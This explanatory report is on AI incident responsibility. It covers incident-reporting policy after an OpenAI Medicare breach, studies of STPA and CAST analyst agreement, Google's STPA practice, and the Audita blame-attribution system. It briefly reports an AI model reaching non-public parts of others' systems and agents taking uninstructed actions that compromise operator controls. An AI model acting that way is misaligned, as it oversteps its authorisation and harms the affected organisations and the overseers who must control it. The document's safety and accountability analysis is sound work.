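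The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Two others are that officials explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, and that they consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. None of these recommendations creates a reporting rule or sets a date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

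The Australian government intends to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and set up a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has not yet decided how many hours or days companies will have. OpenAI and Anthropic have welcomed mandatory reporting, and Anthropic says it would already notify Australian authorities within days.

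OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Other governments are working on the same problem. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists reporting as one of the five stages in these practices. The Mitiga executive objects that the practices are written for organisations that train or test agents, not for those the agents break into. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules.

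### A duty to notify

Australia's plan would require a company to notify the government. In the Medicare case the affected party was a government agency, so one message might have both notified the government and warned the affected party. If an agent breaks into a private clinic's system, the clinic needs a separate warning.

OpenAI's published framework does not name anyone responsible for reporting incidents. The company could give its chief information security officer the following duty, written here as an illustration:

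- **Trigger:** a member of the security team records credible evidence that an OpenAI model has reached a non-public part of somebody else's system.
- **Deadline:** within 72 hours of that record, the officer tells the system's operator and the national cyber authority, even if the investigation is incomplete.
- **Action:** the officer contacts the operator's security staff by telephone and in writing, separates confirmed facts from guesses, and keeps trying until a named person acknowledges the warning. Corrections follow within 24 hours of their discovery.
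- **Means:** the officer can send the notice without approval from lawyers or other executives.
- **Check:** an auditor outside the security department compares the time of each record with the time of each acknowledgement, and reports every missed deadline to the board.

The 72-hour deadline is a judgement call. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have been warned by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was. A shorter deadline would help when an intruder could still be active, but would leave less time to rule out mistakes. With more than 100 organisations to inform, false alarms could become a burden, so the trigger requires credible evidence.

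If the clock starts at the first record, staff could delay it by not writing anything down. The auditor would therefore also need to compare the records with the logs of the agents' activity.

Services Australia would need a smaller duty in return. Its security chief could publish a contact for urgent warnings that reaches the operations centre at any hour, and have someone test it every month.

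## Whether analysts agree and whether the findings prevent incidents

The analysis of OpenAI's late notice included four controllers. Another analyst could reasonably have added the company's lawyers or the Australian cyber coordinator and arrived at different duties. Carlucci and colleagues conceded the same about their diagram of an AI developer. If competent teams would assign the same job to different people, the responsibilities in a control structure depend partly on who drew the structure. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have measured how closely analysts agree. Most of the evidence on whether STPA's findings prevent incidents comes from Google, which uses the method on its own services.

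### Four analyses of one ferry accident

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four independent analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Two used STAMP, and two used AcciMap, Rasmussen's method of mapping decisions and events across the levels of a system.

The two STAMP analyses shared 65 per cent of their causal factors, compared with 38 per cent for the two AcciMap analyses. Filho and colleagues suggest that STAMP's more structured procedure helped the analysts agree. That is plausible, but each percentage comes from a single pair of analyses, so one unusual analyst could have changed it a lot. An earlier conference version of the paper (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) gave the figures as 61 and 31 per cent.

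The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of analyst. The causal factors identified with STAMP and AcciMap overlapped by only 8 per cent. Some of this difference may come from the terms and categories used in each method. Even so, a ferry operator would have received a very different list of problems depending on which analysis it commissioned.

Analysts who agree on the causes of an accident may still assign different duties. For example, two analysts might both conclude that a ship carried too much cargo, but one might ask the port to inspect it and the other might ask the owner to change the loading rules. The 2017 paper found that the recommendations in each study reflected "the focus and knowledge of the analyst".

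### Thirty practitioners and the Uber crash

The test most relevant to AI used the Uber crash in Tempe. For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), researchers trained 30 safety or human factors professionals to use CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of tasks. The participants practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, then had an hour to analyse the Uber crash with each method. They repeated all of this four weeks later.

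The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the method, so they did much of the analysis in advance. For CAST, they gave each participant a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants matched each factor to a mechanism and then chose the type of control or feedback failure from CAST's classification.

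To compare two analyses, the researchers counted hits (H), where both contained the same entry; misses (M) and false alarms (FA), where only one did; and correct rejections (CR), the options that both had passed over. They combined the counts into a correlation:

r = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The result is 1 if the analyses are identical and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The researchers treated 0.8 as a strong correlation and 0.5 as a moderate one.

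| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The first column of scores gives the mean for all 30 participants, and the second gives the median for ten experienced participants, whom the researchers compared with one another after the second session. This difference in experience may explain why CAST users seem to agree with each other slightly more than with their own earlier work.

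Analysts agreed with each other most when they used CAST, and the researchers recommend it especially to people who work alone or in small teams. But its lead over AcciMap comes mostly from the second half of the task. In the first half, analysts agreed about equally on where a problem belonged. In the typical comparison, they placed 61 per cent of the factors on the same CAST mechanism and 57 per cent on the same AcciMap level. CAST users then chose a type of failure from a list, while AcciMap users had to draw links among 37 factors, which left far more room to differ. The researchers also drew 90 comparisons per method from only ten people, so their statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the difference.

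The 61 per cent figure matters most for assigning responsibilities. Two experienced practitioners typically attached about ten of the 17 factors to the same part of the control structure and about seven to different parts, even though they had the same diagram, facts and training. If one analyst puts the Uber operator's phone use under training and another puts it under supervision, the first assigns the fix to the people who train operators and the second to the managers who seldom watched the video.

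Analysts normally have to find the contributing factors and draw the control structure themselves, which gives them more chances to disagree. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), in which three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams agreed more about physical events than about factors higher in the organisation. If STAMP users follow the same pattern, they will agree least about the management and executive levels, where many duties in the earlier cases had no clear owner.

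The Uber crash involved an AI system, but the participants only sorted facts the researchers supplied. No published study appears to have tested whether independent teams draw the same control structure for an AI system, or derive the same responsibilities from it.

### Whether a longer list is a better one

Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, so Hulme, Stanton and colleagues' *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* compared practitioners' results from CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet with an expert analysis. The correlations were again weak to moderate, below the 0.8 the researchers wanted. One of the researchers, Paul Salmon, had helped devise AcciNet, so they had no obvious interest in a poor result. But their standard was itself expert judgement, so practitioners who departed from it may sometimes have noticed something the experts missed.

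Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, applied similar measures to STPA and two other methods for assessing risks in advance. They checked whether analysts could repeat their own results and how well those results matched an expert's. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but its scores were weak to moderate, and the three methods' scores did not differ significantly. Hulme and Stanton still see merit in such methods, provided researchers extend them to make the results more reliable and valid.

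This complicates a common argument for STPA. The slides for a *UMich Aero Lecture* state that controlled studies show the method finds more causal scenarios than older techniques. Extra scenarios are useful if they are real and somebody can act on them. In Hulme and Stanton's test, the longest list was not significantly more accurate than the others, though the test compared only methods based on systems thinking and did not include fault trees or FMEA. When Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on image generators, neither method produced a longer list.

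Companies could instead combine the work of several analysts. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports a test of Net-HARMS, one of the methods Hulme and Stanton compared with STPA. Individual participants performed poorly, but their pooled results matched an expert analysis significantly better. However, pooling also collects everyone's false alarms along with their correct findings. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds noise, which a safety team would then have to sort through before assigning tasks.

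### Google's production services

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Its users there are mainly site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. In a pilot that Google described in 2021, two engineers working part-time for five months identified a set of defects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes Google's conclusion that finding these defects at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

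*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) reports that later analyses each took only weeks of engineering time and together uncovered hundreds of scenarios. Its main example is a program that adjusts quotas, the limits on how much computing capacity each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program reduces the quota. The unsafe control action is reducing it below what the service needs.

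In 2021, a Google program that adjusts quotas received a figure for a critical service's usage that was too low. It worked as designed and calculated a lower quota from that figure. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that a person could intervene, but no one received notice that a reduction was pending. When the program applied the reduction, it caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had concentrated on the rule for adjusting quotas and paid less attention to the feedback the rule depended on.

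Someone could have stopped the change during the waiting period, but no one was responsible for doing so. Google could, for example, have required the on-call engineer for the affected service to approve each proposed cut before it took effect, though Falzone and Sloss do not describe such a rule. They present the outage as a failure that STPA can explain, not one that it prevented.

Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* gives a second example, from the design stage. Klein describes a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps. It would receive files listing all current closures, compare each new file with the previous one, and add any new closures to the map. If it failed to add a closure, that closure would be in both files at the next comparison, so the comparison would show no change and the system would never try again. Google Maps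 might then send drivers into a parade. The system's process model assumed that the previous file matched the map.

Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half. They found three problems in that time and asked for another session. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and found seven design flaws after examining roughly a fifth of the control structure. Those hours included fixing the flaws, which took little work because nobody had built the system yet and the developers only had to rewrite the design document.

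### Who received the findings at Google

The people who would build the road-closure system took part in the analysis and could change the design themselves, so the findings had owners from the start. In the quota program, the engineers who found a problem could not always fix it because, Falzone and Sloss write, the solutions lay in other parts of Google's systems, some of which had seemed unrelated. Google handled this work through quick repairs and its regular planning process. Falzone and Sloss do not specify which team accepted each finding, what deadline it had, or how many findings remain open.

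Klein says on the podcast that his colleagues at Google usually complete only about 20 per cent of an STPA because they have found so much by then. They give priority partly to whatever is easy to fix. This makes sense for a company with limited engineering time, but a serious problem that needs a major redesign by another department could wait indefinitely unless someone has to decide on it by a set date.

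In one scenario from the slides by Klein and colleagues, a new version of a service is producing errors, and an engineer should restore the old version. The developers and the reliability engineers share on-call duty, and each team expects the other to respond to the alert. An STPA can expose this misunderstanding, but a manager still has to draw up a rota that puts one person in charge at any given hour.

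Adoption has been uneven outside the teams with expert help. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that interest in a three-day workshop was high, but only about half of those who registered came, and most who attended did not apply STPA to their own systems. Trainees struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure, which also affects who appears as a controller, and they needed experience and expert guidance to learn it.

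### What counts as a prevented incident

All this evidence comes from Google employees who promote the method inside the company. They know the systems firsthand, but outsiders cannot check which incidents the pilot would have prevented or how the engineers decided this. Counting past incidents also favours the method, because people who know how an outage happened can more easily recognise its cause in an analysis. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* points out that engineers often judge a technology by how many earlier incidents it would have prevented, whereas reliability work only makes incidents less likely.

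Anyone who claims that a finding would have prevented an incident also assumes that somebody would have acted on it. An engineer has to believe the finding, the team has to rank it above other work, and the repair has to be ready before the problem occurs. In the 2021 outage, no one intervened during the several weeks when they could have.

Google could produce stronger evidence. One presenter of Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), *STPA for Software Workshop*, has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical internal systems over five years, according to his biography. With that many systems, the company could choose at random which to analyse next and compare their outages over the following year with those of similar systems still waiting to be analysed.

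The results may not carry over to AI either, because Google's engineers wanted to prevent losses such as outages, data loss and privacy breaches in ordinary software. Holthaus says an STPA scenario can narrow the search for a problem from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, but a trained model has no corresponding lines to correct.

### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about each control action, so researchers have tried using language models for it. Hong and colleagues found the models effective at working through the checklist systematically for their trail assistant. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gave a model a few worked examples, the control structure diagram, and the losses and hazards, and the model produced 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios per prompt.

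An earlier approach showed the model one control action at a time. The researchers argue that showing it the whole diagram instead lets it take account of the rest of the system, and that producing many results together makes them more varied. These are reasons to expect better output, but having many varied results doesn't show that they are correct. The researchers also cite work on another hazard analysis method in which the results were unreliable without human intervention.

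Language models could make analysts agree more without making them more accurate. Two teams that give the same diagram to the same model may receive similar lists of possible failures, including the same mistakes. The model also works from the controllers already in the diagram. If the diagram shows "the developer" as a single box, the model can list dozens of ways the developer could fail without identifying which team should prevent them.

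*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that its developers analysed with STPA. The hazards they identified included rules that change between runs and a tampered description that steers the analysis, so two reports could differ for reasons unrelated to the system under study. Another hazard was that someone might receive a report by email while the tool still had unresolved validation errors. A company using such a tool would need a person to approve each report before anyone assigned duties based on it.

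Researchers could have the models repeat the same analysis several times and compare the results with an expert's, as Hulme and Stanton did with people. To test how the models assign responsibilities, researchers should also have them draw the control structure, since that step determines who can be given a duty.

### If there is no single right answer

Defenders of STPA can reply that the method was never meant to produce identical results. Klein calls it a human-driven process and "a question-prompting engine". *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* similarly argues that questions of reliability suit tools that measure a single variable better than methods that model how parts of a system interact. On this view, two teams that draw different diagrams have both done something useful, because each has written down who it thinks controls what. A colleague can then object to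 a particular arrow, which is much easier than challenging an engineer's unwritten judgement.

This is a good answer when the purpose is to find hazards, because the company can deal with both teams' lists, including hazards that only one team noticed. Combining two assignments of duties, however, can make matters worse. In the on-call scenario, one analyst might assign the alerts to the developers and another to the reliability engineers. Both diagrams would be open to inspection, but a company that accepted both would have recreated the problem.

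Openness also doesn't settle whose judgement prevails. An analyst who reports to the head of operations might, in good faith, draw a control structure that assigns most of the responsibility to the operators. The operators could challenge it only if they saw the diagram and someone with authority was required to consider their objections.

To find out how much its assignments of responsibility depend on the analyst, a company could have two teams separately analyse an AI system before deployment and list an owner and an action for every safety constraint. Where the teams named different owners, management would have to decide who owns the constraint before the system is deployed. If several companies published their results, they would begin to supply the missing test of whether analysts agree about AI systems.

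## From a named controller to someone who must answer

When two teams name different owners for a safety constraint, management can choose one. That owner then has a job to do, but may never have to answer for it. If the job isn't done and somebody gets hurt, the owner could face a court, a reprimand or nothing at all, and the control structure doesn't show which.

### Four senses of "responsible"

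The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the senses of the word in 1968, and a group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York has adapted his list to AI. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four:

| Sense | Meaning | What has to be true | Can an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | A task or duty goes with a position | Somebody assigns the task, or law or morality imposes the duty | Tasks only |
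| Causal | Somebody or something helped to bring the outcome about | It was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome | Yes |
| Moral | Somebody deserves blame | They were a cause, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or expected standard of care | No |
| Legal liability | Somebody faces punishment or must pay compensation | It depends on the law; in negligence, they breached a duty of care and so caused harm within its scope | No |

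The Tempe crash illustrates the test for a cause. The operator's inattention alone was not enough to kill Elaine Herzberg, because she would have survived if the car had braked in time. The car's failure to brake was probably not enough either, since an attentive operator could have stopped the car. Together they were enough, so both count as causes, and neither has to be the main one.

STPA supplies only part of the first sense of responsibility, by giving each controller a task. Its loss scenarios describe causes of accidents that haven't happened, so nobody is causally responsible yet. CAST examines a real accident, so it does deal with causal responsibility. Porter and colleagues list STAMP among the models engineers use to trace causes. CAST analysts also collect evidence about what each controller knew, which a court might want to see, but they don't judge whether the controller deserves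 blame or broke a law.

The autobrake's responsibility, R-4, needed a second sentence about the manufacturer's team because a task is different from a duty. A computer can have the task of braking, but it can't owe anyone a duty to brake, because it is not a legal person and, in Porter and colleagues' view, cannot choose to act otherwise.

Having a duty is normally only one of the conditions for blame or liability, so a person who accepts a duty is not agreeing to take the blame for every accident connected with it. The law can also hold someone liable who did nothing wrong, as when an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently caused. A company may therefore have to answer for a missed duty even if it never assigned that duty to a particular employee.

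Porter and colleagues consider a role well assigned when the duty is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. The criteria of clarity and achievability resemble the tests of action and means for an ownable duty. The criterion about conflicting duties covers problems those tests can miss, such as the conflict of interest that Uber's head of operations faced.

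### The Tempe crash, sense by sense

Several of the same researchers turned the four senses into a way of drawing and checking duties. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, tried it on the Tempe crash, using the NTSB's findings. This is part of their result:

| Finding | Whose role | Legal duty | Contributed to the crash | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driver | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Guilty plea |
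| Little monitoring of the driver | Uber ATG | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | Uber ATG | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber ATG | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators | None available | Yes | None |

All five failings contributed to the crash, but only one broke a known legal duty, and nobody was liable for the other four. The entries for Uber are uncertain. Negligence law imposes a general duty of care even without a regulation about self-driving cars, so a civil court might have found that Uber owed one to people crossing the road. No court decided this, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity.

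They also try to judge moral responsibility. They blame the driver for failing to watch the road and attribute the weak safety culture to Uber. But they count the poor risk analysis only as a cause, since it may not have been voluntary. Staff feared for the organisation's survival and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This is a fair excuse for an engineer but a poor one for the company, whose managers had allowed people to feel unable to speak up.

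To check a set of duties, Ryan and colleagues ask whether each one is missing, duplicated, late, badly performed, given to the wrong party, or given to someone who already has too much to do. These questions resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action, but they are about the duty itself. The Tempe operator can be described as overloaded, because poor risk assessment had led to software that warned her too late, and she had to make up for other people's poor work as well as do her own.

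Ryan and colleagues' second example is a tool they are building to predict complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. It learns from a database that staff at many clinics have maintained over many years. Ryan and colleagues can't name those people, so they represent them with a single figure and a label meaning "one or more". If an error in the old records misleads a doctor, nobody will be able to trace it to whoever made it. The developers can still be responsible for checking the data before they use it.

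### Why Leveson leaves blame out

CAST analysts ask how and why an accident happened, and deliberately avoid asking who was at fault. One reason is that people who expect punishment have a motive to hide what they know. Ryan and colleagues point out that good safety practice depends on staff being able to report incidents without fear of punishment.

The other reason comes from STAMP itself. Following Leveson, Kroll and colleagues argue that individuals will sometimes make bad decisions, but that these lead to accidents only when the system's structure allows it. Dismissing the person who made a bad decision leaves that structure in place.

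Leveson objects to looking for a culprit when the purpose is to prevent the next accident, but she doesn't argue that nobody is ever at fault. She opens her book with a quotation from T. Cuyler Young about people who treat technology as a force with a will of its own, so that they can blame it for everything and excuse themselves.

Leveson requires only that responsibility for safety be "distributed in an appropriate way" across the whole system, from the equipment up to the legislature. Government has to step in if companies can't or won't protect the public, but she thinks it is much better for company management to take responsibility. She also warns that standards can take years to write or change and may lag behind the technology. In AI, that lag can be longer than a model's time on the market.

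It is hard to tell when a company has become unwilling, since its managers will rarely say so. Kroll and colleagues offer a usable rule. A company can bind itself where it has a long-term interest in doing so, such as avoiding downtime or lost data. Where safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests, the obligation has to come from outside. This helps explain why Google's engineers could act on STPA findings about outages, which cost Google money. A company's own incentives would do much less to support a duty to withdraw a profitable model because it harms people who aren't customers.

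### Whether this lets powerful people off

Critics of blame-free analysis can object that it gives everybody an excuse. The AcciMap of the Tempe crash included 19 actors, and each could blame the other 18. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. His examples include the banking crisis that began in 2007 and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

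Kroll and colleagues see AI companies escaping responsibility this way, either because the system is so complicated or because the company treats failures as inevitable. They are writing about the industry, not STAMP, but a method that distributes causes over a whole hierarchy is open to the same misuse. An executive who ignored a warning could use a CAST report to shift some of the blame to the other people it lists.

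The reply is that inquiries focused on the operator protect executives far better. Porter and colleagues describe how the person nearest to the machine becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for the failure of a wider system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. That person can also become a "liability sink", often because they are the easiest to sue. Doctors who use AI advice are at risk of both, because they are supposed to catch its mistakes but may work in hospitals that encourage them to defer to it.

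Kroll and colleagues give the crash of Air France flight 447 as another example. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part that investigators could say had failed. A control structure would also include the people who certify how pilots and autopilots work together, and an analyst would have to ask what the certifiers had missed.

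The reply is right that the method includes parties beyond the operator. CAST identified Uber's management and three levels of government in a case where prosecutors charged only the operator. But the method's usefulness is limited by the level of detail in its diagram. Ryan and colleagues had to treat Uber as a single actor because the public documents don't name the people who made the decisions. An executive can avoid responsibility about as easily when an analysis names only the company as when it gives a long list of causes.

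Thompson proposed creating separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar approach in organisations with unusually good safety records, which share safety work widely, assign accountability for decisions clearly, and investigate failures without making blame the main remedy. So a company can keep its accident analysis free of blame and still hold managers to account, provided that different people do the two jobs. At Uber, the managers' role in the accident was analysed publicly, but they were not publicly held to account.

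### A record of who contributed, and how much

Software could make the second job easier by keeping better evidence. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe such a system for groups of machines commanded by AI, such as warehouse robots that take orders from a language model. They intend it to "feed, not replace" a blame-free CAST analysis. Engineers would use its record to learn why an accident happened, and insurers, regulators and courts would use the same record to learn who had contributed and how much. Du and Chen propose this in a single paragraph of their supplement and do not test the combination.

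In Audita, every participant, whether a model, a robot controller or a human supervisor, signs each message with a private key. Each message includes its intended effect and a list of the earlier messages that prompted it. Audita seals the messages in batches so that altering or deleting one later leaves a trace.

After an accident, the software works back through the record and discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. Among the rest, it looks for sets of messages that would have prevented the accident had they been different, with no message in the set that isn't needed. Each member of such a set receives a degree of responsibility:

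ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

X\* is the set of messages that must change, and W\* is the set of any other messages that the software must keep unchanged for the test to work. Suppose either of two commands would have been enough to make a robot arm hit a worker. If only one were changed, the arm would still hit the worker, so X\* contains both, W\* is empty, and each command gets ½.

A missing message can also be a cause. If a supervisor should have sent a halt message and didn't, the omission and the dangerous command can each get a degree of 1, because changing either one would have prevented the accident. The degrees therefore need not add up to 1, as shares of blame would.

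Before Audita reports a cause, it reruns the incident with that cause removed to confirm that the accident no longer happens. It then reports on each participant under four headings from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. Because breach and causation are separate, Audita can report that a supervisor skipped a required review that would have made no difference, or that a robot caused an injury while following every rule.

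Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models solving school mathematics problems. Three models worked on each problem, a fourth combined their answers, and a wrong final answer counted as an accident. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the model combining the answers shared responsibility, so naming one culprit would have been wrong. Du and Chen measured error as the total gap between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and picked a culprit.

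This comparison favours Audita, because the "correct" degrees come from the same definition of responsibility that it uses. The result shows that Audita computes the definition well, but gives no reason to prefer that definition over another. On 184 existing logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41 per cent of the time, while language models acting as judges were right between 41 and 51 per cent of the time.

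A second set of tests used a simulated factory and took most of its accident types from public records of robot accidents. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, language-model judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Audita named nobody. In another 74, a machine started up and struck a maintenance worker because somebody had failed to send a halt. Audita identified the omission, but the judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the prompt listed whoever should have sent the halt as a candidate. An investigator who starts with a list of who was supposed to act, which STPA can provide, is more likely to notice such an omission.

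Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the list of duties. This changed who was culpable in about 70 per cent of cases. Better evidence about an accident is therefore of limited use if the duties are vague, or if the people who wrote them left themselves out.

### What Audita cannot record

All this evidence comes from simulations and small teams of language models. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or in a working factory. Exact reruns require fixed versions of every model. A company that rents a model from another firm may be unable to guarantee that its version stays fixed, and would then get only a statistical estimate. The method does not cover harm that builds up gradually, with no moment at which the accident occurs.

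Audita also relies only on what is in the record. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination between participants to unrecorded channels, the results left out some of the responsibility, though they assigned nobody more than they deserved. A record of messages between the Tempe car and its driver would likewise have left out the managers' earlier decision to remove the second operator.

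Each duty has to be a rule that a program can check against the messages a participant sent and received. The calendar agent's rule about sending one email to each attendee would qualify. A manager's duty to assess the risk before removing a safeguard would be much harder to express this way. Audita is therefore likely to be most precise about the duties of operators and machines, and a careless company could use its records to help blame operators for failures they had little control over.

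Du and Chen's method may also find language models culpable. On Porter and colleagues' account, nobody can sensibly blame or sue a model, so a finding against one leaves open which person or company must answer for it. Du and Chen acknowledge that their verdicts are material for human and legal judgement. Who answers for each model would have to be decided before the accident, when the company registers the duties.

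### When the analysis becomes a ritual

Written duties can also fail simply because people do nothing beyond writing them. In their July 2026 paper, Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the greater the risk that people will treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. An analysis is valid only for the system as modelled, and describing the modelled parts in more detail does not cover what the model leaves out.

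They recommend applying the method to AI, as Kroll himself has done, but they worry about how organisations use documents. They borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" from Michael Power's work on auditing, and cite research on employers who produced the minimum paperwork against sexual harassment without changing much else. Having many irrelevant documents can be worse than having none, because they hide the decisions that matter.

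A company has legal reasons to produce a long list of loss scenarios. Developers of dangerous systems often write a safety case, and Ryan and colleagues explain that lawyers may later use this document to judge who had which duties and whether they met them. The researchers hope it will protect engineers who worked carefully, and it could. But it could also protect a company that listed 250 loss scenarios and fixed none of them, unless a court asks what happened to each one. A claimant's lawyer could use the same list to show what the company could foresee.

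Appointing a critic is not enough. Kroll and colleagues report that an official devil's advocate tends to have little effect when colleagues know that the dissent is part of the procedure. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that people don't have to win the argument again each time.

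Google's reliability engineers work under an agreement of this kind, known as an error budget. Leaders decide in advance how much unreliability they will accept from a service, and once the service exceeds that amount, the engineers can hold back new features. Leaders can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An AI developer could attach a similar rule to an STPA. If a safety constraint had no owner, or its owner had missed the deadline, the developer would delay the release, and an executive who released the model anyway would have to sign a statement explaining why.

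### Who draws the boundary

Such a rule covers only the constraints in the analysis, and somebody chose which ones to include. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry once described safety as a matter of "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". Education and enforcement concerned drivers, and engineering concerned roads. The industry had defined the problem to exclude everything the manufacturers controlled. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader expanded the definition to include the car, especially the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the vehicle. Manufacturers could then have a duty to reduce those injuries, for example with seat belts.

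An analyst who draws a control structure also chooses whom to leave out. Carlucci and colleagues left out society and the regulator, and Jatho and colleagues did not analyse the legislators who required doctors to use the risk score. Ryan and colleagues left Herzberg out of their drawing because she had no task in the system. Each choice is defensible, but the analyst cannot assign duties to people outside the boundary, and those of them who are at risk cannot use the analysis to claim that somebody owed them a duty.

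The person paying for the analysis usually has the most influence over its boundary. A safety manager at an AI company may find it more awkward to include the board than to include users who misuse the product. One remedy is to require a short list of every party that could have prevented each loss but is missing from the diagram, with the reason for each omission. An outside reviewer could then challenge the list. Kroll and colleagues would go further and open the definition of the losses to democratic discussion, since a harm that nobody has listed as a loss leads to no duty.

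### What could make a duty binding

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a standard for STPA, J3307, in 2025. Anyone who follows it has to draw a control structure, which is one of STPA's steps. The standard is voluntary unless a contract, regulator or law requires it, and SAE can't fine anyone for not following it.

A standard can still gain some legal force. Ryan and colleagues note that courts may use industry standards to decide the extent of a duty of care and whether someone breached it. This works best when a profession agrees on good practice, and there is little agreement yet in machine learning. A customer could also write J3307 into a contract and sue a supplier that ignored it. But a supplier generally owes contractual duties only to its customer, so only the state that bought a prescription score could enforce such a clause, not a patient who was refused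 treatment.

Legislation can make a company responsible to people it has no contract with. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires organisations to protect their employees and other people affected by their work, and those that fail can face criminal penalties. Official guidance treats assessing risks in advance as fundamental. The Act predates STAMP and doesn't require a control structure, but a company could use one to show which manager had to control which risk. The table for Uber might have fewer entries of "none known" if Arizona had imposed a comparable duty on companies testing self-driving cars.

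The audits in Illinois's SB 315 address a different weakness, the lack of a check, but an audit is less useful when the duty it examines isn't assigned to anyone in particular. If a company writes in its framework that "we" will report incidents, an auditor can find out whether somebody sent a report, but not who should have sent a missing one. A lawmaker could fix this without mentioning STPA, by requiring the company to give the auditor a list of duties with the job title of the person responsible for each.

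The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than California's SB 53 because it is voluntary. A company that breaks the accord may be embarrassed, but nobody can impose a legal penalty under it. SB 53 carries financial penalties, which give a company's lawyers a better reason to ask who is preparing the next summary of risks from internal use.

Penalties on the company don't always reach the person who has to act, and that person may be junior to those who want the work to continue. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, where legal protection lets people report hazards without risking their careers. For a manager with the power to pause a model, an equivalent would be an employment contract that rules out dismissal or loss of a bonus for pausing it in good faith. The manager could then be held to the duty without risking their job or bonus to carry it out.
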